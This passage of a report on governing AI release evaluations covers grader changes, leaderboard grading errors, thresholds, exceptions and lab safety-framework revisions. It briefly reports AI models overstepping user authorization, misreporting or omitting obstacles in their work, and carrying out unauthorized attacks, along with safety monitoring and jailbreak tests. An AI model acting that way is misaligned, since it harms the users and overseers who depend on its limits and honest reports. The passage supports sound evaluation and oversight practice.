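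Suppose a new grader scores the candidate that has 15 truly unsafe answers. The old grader counted 14 unsafe answers for the candidate and 9 for the released model, while the new one counts 9 and 4. The gap is still 5, so a paired comparison looks unchanged, but the candidate now passes the absolute limit. The new grader may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more failures, and reviewers can't tell which from the totals.

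To compare a new grader with the current one, the team can run both on the stored answers of several models. People who don't know which grader gave which verdict should then read every answer the graders disagree on, along with a random sample of the rest, because both graders can miss the same failure. The team should do this between release decisions and pin the new grader in the next version of the release set.

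A release team should not expect to convert old scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models' scores on two versions of a test that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. The new version shifted the scores and also stretched the differences between models. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take roughly 23 to 31 models scored on both versions, which is more than most release teams will have.

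### Grading errors that raise no alarm

A developer can also change the grading by accident. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated scores on two public leaderboards from their stored records, without rerunning any models.

On one of them, HAL, AI agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer. A general-purpose agent program appeared to be 13 points worse than one written specially for the test. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general program often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. HAL had graded only 51% of its conversations and stored the rest as failures, compared with 98% graded for the specialized program. When Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the general program's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, a tie. (Much of the gain came from tasks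 that an agent passes by leaving the database alone, but the same rule had already applied to its rival.)

In a safety test, ungraded answers could make a model look safer, just as missing ones can. Liu recommends reporting the share of conversations the grader reached.

Another problem in HAL's records was that the software added the grader's steps to the list of the agent's actions. The grader took these steps when it replayed the reference solution to work out the correct result. This affected 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record listed the complete correct solution. A safety reviewer could blame or credit a model for actions the grader took.

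The second leaderboard, τ²-bench, lets users grade stored conversations again with newer code. Liu found three kinds of trouble with this.

A correction to the banking test reordered the leaderboard even though it was sound and the maintainers had announced it. They had warned that scores would not be comparable and published the results from before and after the change. No pass became a fail, but 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 entries swapped places, and one model rose from ninth to a tie for fifth.

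In the airline test, the maintainers changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks and listed the changes without warning that they affected comparisons. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 stored conversations, 77 verdicts flipped, some to a pass and some to a fail. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points. A small change in the total can hide many changed verdicts, since 40 flips one way and 37 the other would move the total by only 3. Liu therefore wants a list of the changed verdicts published with every re-grade.

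The telecom test was worse. The re-grading program identified a certain type of run by the agent's name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those files, the program rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools, so the replayed actions failed and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual actions but raised no error, and it still printed an ordinary-looking score.

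A drop of 82 points is obvious, but a similar fault that moved a safety score by half a point could easily pass for a real result. To guard against this with little effort, the team reruns the old grader on the stored answers before trusting a new one, and confirms that it reproduces the recorded verdicts. If it doesn't, something other than the intended change is affecting the result. Liu checked the re-grading set-up in this way and reproduced an official banking score of 24.74%.

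Liu's own first analysis missed 73 conversations that the grader had reached, and Liu later published a correction. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added notices to the website, but left the archived scores unchanged. Anyone who had already downloaded the records would not see the notices, so Liu suggests keeping a list of known errors with the data.

### Correcting one answer from stored replies

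Correcting a single label is much simpler, provided the models' answers are still on file. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, using a program to compare each reply with an answer key. One question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after an episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The key gave 10 years or until age 21, from a 2017 review. The guideline had cut the 10 years to 5 in 2020, long before the first test run, so this was a wrong label and not a change of policy. Nineteen models lost the point for giving the current rule, and eight earned it for giving the outdated one.

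Epstein corrected the key and scored the stored replies again, without running any model. Eighteen models gained a point and eight lost one. (The nineteenth had given the right answer but also declined to answer, so it still got no credit.)

The models had also answered a second form of the question, which included the outdated text of the rule. A new answer key could not fix those replies, because the models had read the wrong rule. Epstein marked all 28 as unmeasured instead of guessing how the models would have answered the correct form.

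Epstein wanted to know whether the best model was clearly above or below 95% accuracy. According to the report, the correction raised GPT-6 Astra Pro's score from 126 to 127 correct answers out of 137, which left the verdict undecided. Before the correction, one more wrong key among the answers counted as correct would have changed the verdict to a fail, whereas afterwards it would have taken two. One doctor wrote all the keys and nobody has reviewed them independently, so two more mistakes are quite possible.

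An earlier repair to the same benchmark was harder to interpret. Epstein found that some correct answers had been marked wrong because their wording differed from the key, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". Epstein turned 11 such questions into multiple choice and ran every model on them again. Every model's score rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points after the larger of two rounds of changes, which covered nine of the questions. Fairer scoring and the easier format both contributed to the rise, but the data don't show how much each contributed.

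### When a correction can apply to the current candidate

If someone reports a mistake before the candidate's run, the team can correct it, freeze a new version and score the candidate on that. A mistake that comes to light after a fail needs stricter conditions. A correction should count for the current candidate only if:

- the label contradicts the policy that was in force at the freeze, or the grading software fails to do what its written specification requires;
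- blind reviewers have read all the recorded passes as well as the failures;
- the team applies the same correction to every model whose result it could affect;
- the team reports the original result next to the corrected one, and someone outside the development team approves the change.

Suppose a candidate has 11 recorded unsafe answers, one of them recorded because the prompt about the user's own door was mislabeled. If a full review finds no other errors, the count drops to 10 and the candidate passes the corrected version. If the review also finds one missed failure, the count stays at 11 and the candidate still fails.

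Rewritten prompts, new policies and new grader models have to wait for the next release decision. People who switched graders before then would know that the old grader had failed their candidate, and the SURE results suggest that they could often find another that would pass it. Repairing a program that misreads "not unsafe" as "unsafe" involves no such choice.

An unsafe answer that the grader missed should count as a failure as soon as the team finds it, even if they find it by accident. Waiting for the next version to count it would mean releasing a model that the team knows has exceeded the limit.

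Even a review that covers answers graded as passes and as failures can be biased if the team does it only when a candidate fails. A candidate with 8 recorded unsafe answers, 1 false alarm and 5 missed failures actually gave 12 unsafe answers, but the team won't find the errors if it reviews only candidates that fail. The team should therefore decide before scoring which results will get a full review, for example any count from 5 to 15, and read a random sample of the answers graded as passes for other candidates. Reading 1,000 answers at two minutes each takes one person about 33 hours, or 67 hours in total if two people each read them all. A team that doesn't have time for this before the release date has to accept the fail or ask for an exception.

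## Changing a pass threshold or granting an exception

If a candidate model fails the frozen set and a review of the labels doesn't change the result, the developer can still release it by raising the limit for this and every later model, or by granting an exception for this model alone. When judging either decision, it helps to know that a limit of 10 unsafe answers in 1,000 guarantees less than it seems to.

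### What a limit of ten guarantees

A developer should base the pass threshold on how much harm it is willing to accept. Suppose it expects 200,000 requests a month like those in its release set, and has a filter that stops 90% of the model's unsafe answers. If it will accept at most 200 unsafe answers a month reaching users, the model's unsafe rate can be at most 200 / (200,000 × 0.1), or 1.0%. The test has to run with the filter off because the calculation already accounts for it. The developer also has to measure the filter's 90% rate on this model's own unsafe answers, because a request that causes the model to fail may cause the filter to fail too.

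Laboratories rarely publish a calculation like this. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that it sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated capability tests in advance, and that staff choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. The main text gives no figures for either. Crossing a threshold also doesn't determine the outcome by itself, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. The group can therefore discount a broken test, but also a sound test with an inconvenient result.

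Even a well-chosen limit has to allow for chance. A model with a true unsafe rate of exactly 1.0% gives 10 or fewer unsafe answers in 1,000 about 58% of the time. After a result of 10, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the unsafe rate is about 1.7%. At that rate, a model would give 10 or fewer unsafe answers only 5% of the time. A developer whose candidate scores 10 can therefore say that it met the limit, but can't claim with 95% confidence that its unsafe rate is below 1%.

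To support that claim, the candidate can give at most 4 unsafe answers. A model with a true rate of unsafe answers of 1.0% gives 4 or fewer 2.9% of the time, but 5 or fewer 6.6% of the time, which is too often. The stricter limit also fails many good models, as the following table shows.

| True unsafe rate | Chance of passing with a limit of 4 | With a limit of 10 | With a limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
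| 0.2% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1.0% | 3% | 58% | 95% |
| 1.5% | under 1% | 12% | 57% |
| 2.0% | under 1% | 1% | 15% |

A larger test reduces this problem. With 3,000 prompts, a limit of 20 supports the same claim that the true rate is below 1%, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes about 92% of the time instead of 44%. A developer that can't assemble 3,000 good prompts has to decide which mistake it would rather make and should record that choice with the limit. All these figures depend on the prompts being a random sample of the requests that matter, which is rarely exactly true.

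### Thresholds for a comparison

A paired rule, which compares the candidate with the previous model on the same prompts, needs a threshold too. Suppose the candidate answers 12 prompts unsafely that the previous model answered safely, and 3 prompts the other way round. If neither model is worse than the other, each of these 15 changes is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of 12 or more going against the candidate is

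(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.018

where the four numbers count the ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Under a rule that blocks a candidate when the probability is below 0.05, this one fails. With 11 changes for the worse and 4 for the better, the probability would be 0.059 and the candidate would pass. A team that moved the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.01 after seeing the result would also turn the 12-to-3 fail into a pass, so the cut-off belongs in the manifest.

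A drawback of this kind of rule is that a smaller test is easier to pass. On 500 prompts, 6 changes for the worse and 1 for the better would be a decline of 1.0 percentage point, slightly more than the 0.9 points in the first example, but the probability is about 0.06, so the candidate passes.

The developer can avoid this by requiring evidence that the candidate is not worse by more than a set margin, such as 1 point. Drug researchers call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose the candidate has 9 changes for the worse and 3 for the better on 1,000 prompts. The first kind of rule passes it because the p-value is 0.07. It fails the non-inferiority test because its unsafe rate is 0.6 points higher, with an upper 95% bound on the increase of about 1.2 points. However, a small margin requires a large set. On 1,000 prompts, even a candidate with 6 changes each way, and so no net decline, has an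 upper bound of nearly 0.6 points and would fail with a margin of half a point.

### Moving the limit after the result

Suppose a candidate gives 14 unsafe answers and the team raises the limit from 10 to 15. The higher limit does little to protect a safer model from bad luck, because a model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 0.5% already passed about 99% of the time. But it raises the chance of passing from 12% to 57% for a model with a true rate of 1.5%. The safer model was about eight times as likely to pass as the other under the old limit, and is less than twice as likely under the new one.

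Those figures are also too generous, because they are calculated with the limit fixed at 15 whatever the result. A team that raises the limit to 15 after a score of 14 might have raised it to 20 after a score of 18.

A team can make a late correction to fix a transcription error. For example, if the approved document states a limit of 15 but someone typed 10 into the manifest, the team can restore 15 in a new version, provided that the document is dated before the run and someone outside the team holds a copy. Without such a copy, the new figure can apply only from the next release decision.

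### Good and bad reasons for a new limit

A team that wants a different limit usually gives one of five reasons, and they don't deserve equal weight.

| Reason | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate of harm | Twice as many harmful requests arrive as expected | Recalculate the limit for the next version |
| New safeguards | The filter now stops 95% of unsafe answers | Recalculate, after measuring the filter on this model's failures |
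| Measurement error | The grader flags harmless answers | Repair the grader and leave the limit alone |
| Competition | A rival releases a model with weaker safeguards | Show that the total harm would not rise, or leave the limit alone |
| Schedule | The launch event is on Tuesday | Delay the launch or ask for an exception |

In the calculation that gave a limit of 1.0%, a filter that stops 95% of unsafe answers instead of 90% would justify raising the limit to 2.0%. If the number of harmful requests has meanwhile doubled to 400,000 a month, the two changes cancel out and the limit stays at 1.0%. A team that updates only the filter figure makes the same mistake as a reviewer who rereads only the failures. It should update every input whenever it updates one. A growing company may dislike the result, since more users mean a stricter limit unless the safeguards also improve.

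Measurement error is often real, but it doesn't justify raising the limit by a fixed amount. If a grader wrongly flags about 4 safe answers in every run, raising the limit by 4, to 14, accounts for those flags but not for the unsafe answers the grader misses. Both kinds of mistake also vary from model to model, so no fixed allowance fits the next candidate.

A rival's release can change how much harm a developer's model adds, because someone refused by one model may get help from another. It doesn't make an unsafe answer less harmful. The argument for relaxing a threshold after a rival's release is strongest when the rival's model is freely available and just as capable. It is weak when the developer's model is better, since people who want to do harm will prefer the better model.

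A deadline gives no information about risk, so it can't justify a new threshold. At most, it can explain why someone is asking for an exception.

It also helps to ask whether the team could have foreseen the reason for the change when it set the limit. New evidence about harm is often a surprise, but a team can usually foresee pressure from competitors and launch dates. A developer that intends to drop a limit under such pressure should say so from the start.

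### Is it harmless to tighten a limit?

Many people would let a team tighten a limit through a simpler approval process than it needs to loosen one. A model that failed the old limit would also fail a stricter one, and a developer should be able to act on a suspicion of danger before it has proof. Loosening a limit should require evidence that the risk is lower than the developer had thought.

A team that wants to tighten a threshold can reasonably be asked for less evidence, but it should still follow the procedure, because a lower limit fails more good models. If a developer cuts the limit from 10 unsafe answers to 4, a model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 0.5% fails 56% of the time. Teams whose models fail will ask for exceptions, and a strict limit with routine exceptions can be worse than a moderate limit that people respect. A low limit on unsafe answers also favors models that refuse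 harmless requests, unless the check on needless refusals is equally strict.

Tightening one category's limit can also hide the loosening of another's. The limits in the invented set were 4 for weapons, 5 for hacking and 7 for burglary and fraud. Suppose a team lowers the burglary and fraud limit from 7 to 3 and raises the hacking limit from 5 to 8. The limits now add up to 15 instead of 16, so the team could describe the new version as stricter overall. Yet the earlier candidate with 8 unsafe answers on hacking would now meet every category limit.

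A developer can also tighten a limit just to appear stricter. If a candidate has already scored 3, the developer can lower the limit to 4 without causing the model to fail, then announce that it passed a stricter test. The score is no stronger evidence of safety than it was under the old limit, but readers will think that the model had a real chance of failing.

A stricter rule can delay the research that makes models safer. OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for experiments and a new system for monitoring the company's most capable models. The monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Many experiments had to stop until staff had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which suggests that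 the new rules had interrupted some of that work too. The rules may well have been justified anyway, since OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company.

A reasonable compromise is to require a new version, a bridging run and a written reason whether a developer tightens or loosens a pass threshold, and to apply the change from the next release decision. A developer seldom needs to tighten the threshold for the current candidate, because a severe finding can already block the release without any change to the set. A developer that does tighten a threshold should also decide whether models already on the market have to meet it.

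### What an exception should contain

The following recommended form is an invented example for a candidate with 12 unsafe answers.

```
exception:     7-A, number 1
candidate:     build 2026-10-02, with its settings and filter
failed_check:  harmful-requests 7-A, 12 unsafe, limit 10
evidence:      two people read all 1,000 answers; 7 of the 12
               failures concern break-ins, none concerns weapons
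compensation:  verified accounts only; staff review flagged
               conversations within a day and can suspend users
scope:         20,000 business users, no public access
owner:         one named manager
expires:       2026-12-01, or at the next model update
on_expiry:     access ends
follow_up:     repaired model, full run on the current set plus
               300 new prompts about break-ins, by 2026-11-16
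```

The record of the failed check should include the actual count, because "narrowly missed the limit" could mean anything from 11 to 15 failures. The evidence should show what, if anything, the failures have in common. Twelve unrelated mistakes are a different problem from seven answers that all help someone break into a house, because an attacker can learn to repeat a failure that follows a pattern.

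The compensating safeguards have to reduce the particular risk that the model failed on, and should be ones the test can't measure. Adding a filter that blocks burglary advice would create a new candidate, which the team should run on the set instead of asking for an exception. Identity checks and human review don't change the answers, so they belong in the exception. The exception's scope limits the damage if the safeguards turn out to be weak. A rate of 12 unsafe answers per 1,000 difficult requests may be tolerable with 20,000 business users, even though it wouldn't be with 200 million members of the public.

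The owner of an exception is responsible for making sure the follow-up test takes place. The owner should be one person, because members of a team or committee can each assume that someone else is doing it. An expiry date works only if access ends by default. If the exception continues until someone objects, it will probably become permanent, because by then customers depend on the model and nobody wants to be the one to withdraw it. A renewal should count as a new exception and require new evidence.

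The follow-up test adds 300 new prompts in case the developer trained the repaired model on the 12 it failed. If the model answers all 300 safely, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its unsafe rate on such prompts is below 1%. Chance can also affect this test, since a model with a true unsafe rate of 0.2% would give at least one unsafe answer about 45% of the time. The team should therefore decide beforehand what it will do after a single failure.

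An exception for a missing check needs more caution than one for a narrow fail. A developer whose model scores 12 knows roughly how unsafe the model is, but if outside testers cancel and nobody runs the test, the developer doesn't know whether the score would have been 2 or 40. A sensible policy would also list in advance the checks that nobody may waive, such as those for help with biological weapons.

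### How repeated exceptions become the rule

If a developer grants an exception every time a candidate scores between 11 and 15, its effective limit is 15, even if the manifest lists a lower one. A model with a true rate of 1.5% then has the same 57% chance of release as it would under an official limit of 15. An official change would at least have had a new version number and a stated reason.

The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which rubber rings were supposed to seal. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, found that NASA had known for years about damage to the seals. In July 1985, after engineers found that gas had damaged both a seal and its backup on an earlier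 flight, the manager of NASA's booster project imposed a launch constraint. This formally barred flights until the problem was solved or someone justified going ahead. He then waived it for each of the six flights immediately before the accident.

According to the commission, the senior officials who reviewed Challenger's readiness to fly knew nothing about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider constraints and waivers. The commission also concluded that NASA had accepted a growing risk partly because earlier flights had returned safely despite it, which Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared to Russian roulette.

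Six successes are weak evidence that a risk is small. If each waived flight had a 5% chance of disaster, six in a row would still go well 74% of the time. Six model releases without a known incident may be even weaker evidence, because misuse of a model, unlike the loss of a shuttle, can go unnoticed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's staff were mostly following the rules, since waivers were an official procedure and each decision looked reasonable given the one before. A formal exception procedure is therefore not much protection by itself. Whoever considers the seventh request needs to see the previous six and the number of failures each one excused.

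A simple recommended rule is that a second exception to the same check within a year triggers a review, after which the developer either fixes the problem or openly proposes a new limit. An AI developer has one more reason to be strict about when exceptions expire. Each of NASA's waivers covered a flight of about a week, but a released model keeps answering requests until someone withdraws it.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

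No laboratory has published the history of a threshold in its release set, but OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly changed their safety frameworks. Those frameworks set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs rather than how many unsafe answers it may give, so they are only loosely comparable to pass thresholds, but the companies were under similar pressures.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), this was the first change since the framework appeared in December 2023. A new clause on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that reducing its own safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase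 the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes in the industry.

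Fortune (2025) emphasized how much OpenAI's new rules permitted. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Under the new rules, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, or even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The change is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what the model could do without them.

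The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* harshly criticizes much of the document but approves of the clause. Its author doesn't trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rivals, but thinks that a promise to announce any reduction is better than no promise, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The author's main complaint is that OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could describe almost any level of protection.

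One advantage of the clause is that OpenAI wrote down the conditions before it needed them, which is also the point of freezing a limit before a test. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it is easy to be more protective than a careless rival. In the invented set, if a rival's model answered 5% of the prompts unsafely, a developer could raise its own limit from 1.0% to 4% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and that condition depends on what counts as "meaningfully". The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, so a rival's release could influence a decision without anyone invoking the clause or announcing a change.

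### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups precautions into AI Safety Levels. The security standard for the third level, ASL-3, describes which kinds of thieves the company must be able to keep away from a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and excluded "sophisticated insiders" (roughly, employees with access to the systems that process the weights) from that standard. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

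Anthropic treated the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it, and that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees the exclusion covered. Both could be right, because few companies can protect themselves against a determined employee with legitimate access, and the original standard may have been unrealistic. The dates don't show whether Anthropic reached that conclusion because its security was about to fall short for Opus 4, but if it did, the revision resembles raising the limit to 15 after a score of 14.

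In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a new version of Anthropic's policy rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

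A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. If Anthropic's pledge lapses in those conditions, it applies mainly when the company has little to lose by pausing. The argument for adding this condition has some merit, since less careful developers will build the most capable models if only the most careful one stops. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the original commitment, so it could have included the condition from the beginning.

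### OpenAI's rewrite of August 2026

OpenAI's next revision began with a move toward stricter rules. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. On 18 August, it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release, citing Astra's abilities and the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI insisted the new measures were more than a reaction to the attack.

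OpenAI also accepted delays. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. The company restarted the large run on 28 August.

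According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Under the 2025 framework, if a model reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI was to halt its further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it declared that Astra had reached the level, and it judged the model's safeguards sufficient under the existing framework.

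OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains in words what such safeguards must do, for example "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model against well-protected systems. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no pass threshold for these tests, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% met one set in advance or OpenAI judged the result good enough after seeing it.

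By late September, OpenAI was working on a stricter standard for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still writing the framework for it.

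Later in the year, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different way to handle competition. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan for thresholds that all developers would share, so that careful developers don't lose ground. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could move as safety techniques improve. This addresses a weakness in the 2025 clause, which could give one company a reason to lower its standards because another's were low. Unlike a company's own framework, the plan depends on rivals agreeing to it.

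### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a failed check did stop a release. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for an October launch, after internal safety tests. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done.

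The new model was better in other respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays that it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. The two results are probably connected, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle has more chances to overstep its instructions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That sounds like a narrow fail, and a company would be tempted to grant an exception to a more useful model that only just failed.

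OpenAI also had commercial reasons to go ahead. The news came a day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expects sceptics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it, because OpenAI and its competitors have strong financial reasons to decide differently next time.

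The case is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's checks can stop a model, because the decision was expensive, but it is much weaker evidence of how those checks work. The Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations, and the press accounts give neither the scores nor the pass mark. OpenAI's card for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, includes tests of whether a model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about coding work or a broken search tool. The two failed evaluations may be among these. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 missed an absolute limit or did worse than its predecessor, since Jain's remarks fit either. It is also unclear whether OpenAI set the rule before it saw the results.

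If the rule compared the new model with its predecessor, the protection it gave depended largely on how safe the predecessor was. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. On the day the Journal's report appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A successor could match GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests and still have that problem.

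OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and to keep improving the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Seven weeks later, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A similar fault was one of those that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. The passage does not show whether the new models improved enough to meet the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard in between.

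## Who approves a change and what the record must show

A dated change record would show whether OpenAI altered its standard between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. For every change to a release set, such a record lists what changed, why, who approved it, which results the approvers had already seen, and how the scores changed. The record is of little use if the person who wants the model released also approves the change and writes the entry, so a developer has to assign these roles to different people.

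### Four roles

The division below is recommended practice, since no laboratory has published who approves changes to its release set.

The proposer asks for the change and writes down the reason. Anyone can propose a change, including the engineer whose model has just failed, because the people who study failures are often the first to notice a wrong label. The technical reviewer checks whether the proposal is correct, for example by organizing a blind review of a disputed label or comparing a new grader with human judgements. The approver decides whether the change goes into the set and which candidate it first applies to. The record keeper writes the entry, stores the old version, and sends the new manifest's hash to someone outside the team.

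The approver must be independent of the model's schedule. Working in a different department is not enough, because an approver whose bonus depends on the launch, or whose manager has promised customers a date, still has a reason to approve the change. An organization can check for independence by asking who would complain to the approver about a delay, and whether that person could hold back the approver's career.

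The approver should decide in two steps. First, the approver should read the policy, the proposed label and the reviewers' findings, without any scores, and decide whether the correction is right. Only then should the approver look at the scores and decide whether the correction can count for the current candidate. Someone who already knows that a change lowers the number of unsafe answers from 11 to 10 will find it hard to judge the label on its merits. In a small office, the approver may have already heard the result, and if so, the record should include that fact.

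The record keeper should log refused proposals as well as approved ones. If a team asks for nine label changes after a fail and gets one, a log of only approved changes would show what looks like a single careful correction. Readers need to see the other eight requests to know how hard the team pushed for changes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar division of roles for a different decision, the choice of safeguards for a new model. Specialist teams test the model for dangerous capabilities and write a report, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, critiques it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decide. The chief executive is responsible for the launch as well as for safety. That is defensible when the question is how much risk the company will accept, because someone with authority over the whole business has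 to take responsibility for the answer. But a chief executive is a poor choice to decide whether a label contradicts a written policy, because that is a factual question.

### Which change needs which approval

| Kind of change | Approver | Earliest use | What to score again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error that no model or grader sees, such as a misspelled column name | Technical reviewer | Next run, under a new letter | No model, but rerun the scoring code on stored verdicts to confirm that the results match |
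| Typing error in a prompt | Independent approver | Next release decision | Every model in the comparison, on that prompt |
| Added or removed item | Independent approver | Next release decision, and at least 14 days after approval | Released model and candidate, on the new items |
| Relabelling to match the existing policy | Independent approver | At once if nobody has scored the candidate, otherwise only after a full blind review | Every model's stored answer to that prompt |
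| Relabelling after a policy change | Independent approver | Next release decision, and at least 14 days after approval | Every model's stored answers to the affected prompts |
| New grader | Independent approver | Next release decision, and at least 14 days after approval | All stored answers, with both graders |
| Threshold | Independent approver and the executive who answers for the harm | Next release decision, and at least 14 days after approval | No new answers, but apply both limits to the stored counts |
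| Exception | Independent approver and the same executive | Two working days after the request | Nothing now, but a follow-up test by a fixed date |

The phrase "next release decision" needs a definition. Without one, a team could avoid the waiting rule by withdrawing a failed candidate on Monday and resubmitting it on Tuesday as a new decision. A failed candidate and its repaired versions should count as one decision until the developer releases or abandons the model.

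The 14 days give colleagues time to object. They would not be enough by themselves, since a team could hold a failed candidate for two weeks until a new threshold takes effect. The two working days for an exception give the approver time to read the evidence before deciding, and a launch event the next morning doesn't count as an emergency.

No change to the set needs a faster approval route. A severe finding can already block a release without changing the set, and the only other reason to hurry is to let a model through. A fast track makes sense for stopping a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, staff can ask the company's Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review if a risk of severe harm develops quickly.

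### Keeping the roles apart in a small team

A company with five employees probably can't spare anyone to be a full-time approver, but it can insist that nobody approves a change they proposed. If it has to combine two roles, the technical reviewer can also keep the record, because hash copies held outside the company would expose any later edit. A code repository can handle much of the clerical work by blocking changes to the release files until a named second person approves them. The repository's administrator can usually switch that protection off, so the outside copies are still necessary.

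The approver doesn't have to be an AI specialist. A lawyer, an accountant or a board member can check that two people labelled the prompt blind, that reviewers read the passes as well as the failures, and that the record lists the scores of every affected model. But they can't judge a label on a chemistry prompt, so they have to rely on the technical reviewer for that.

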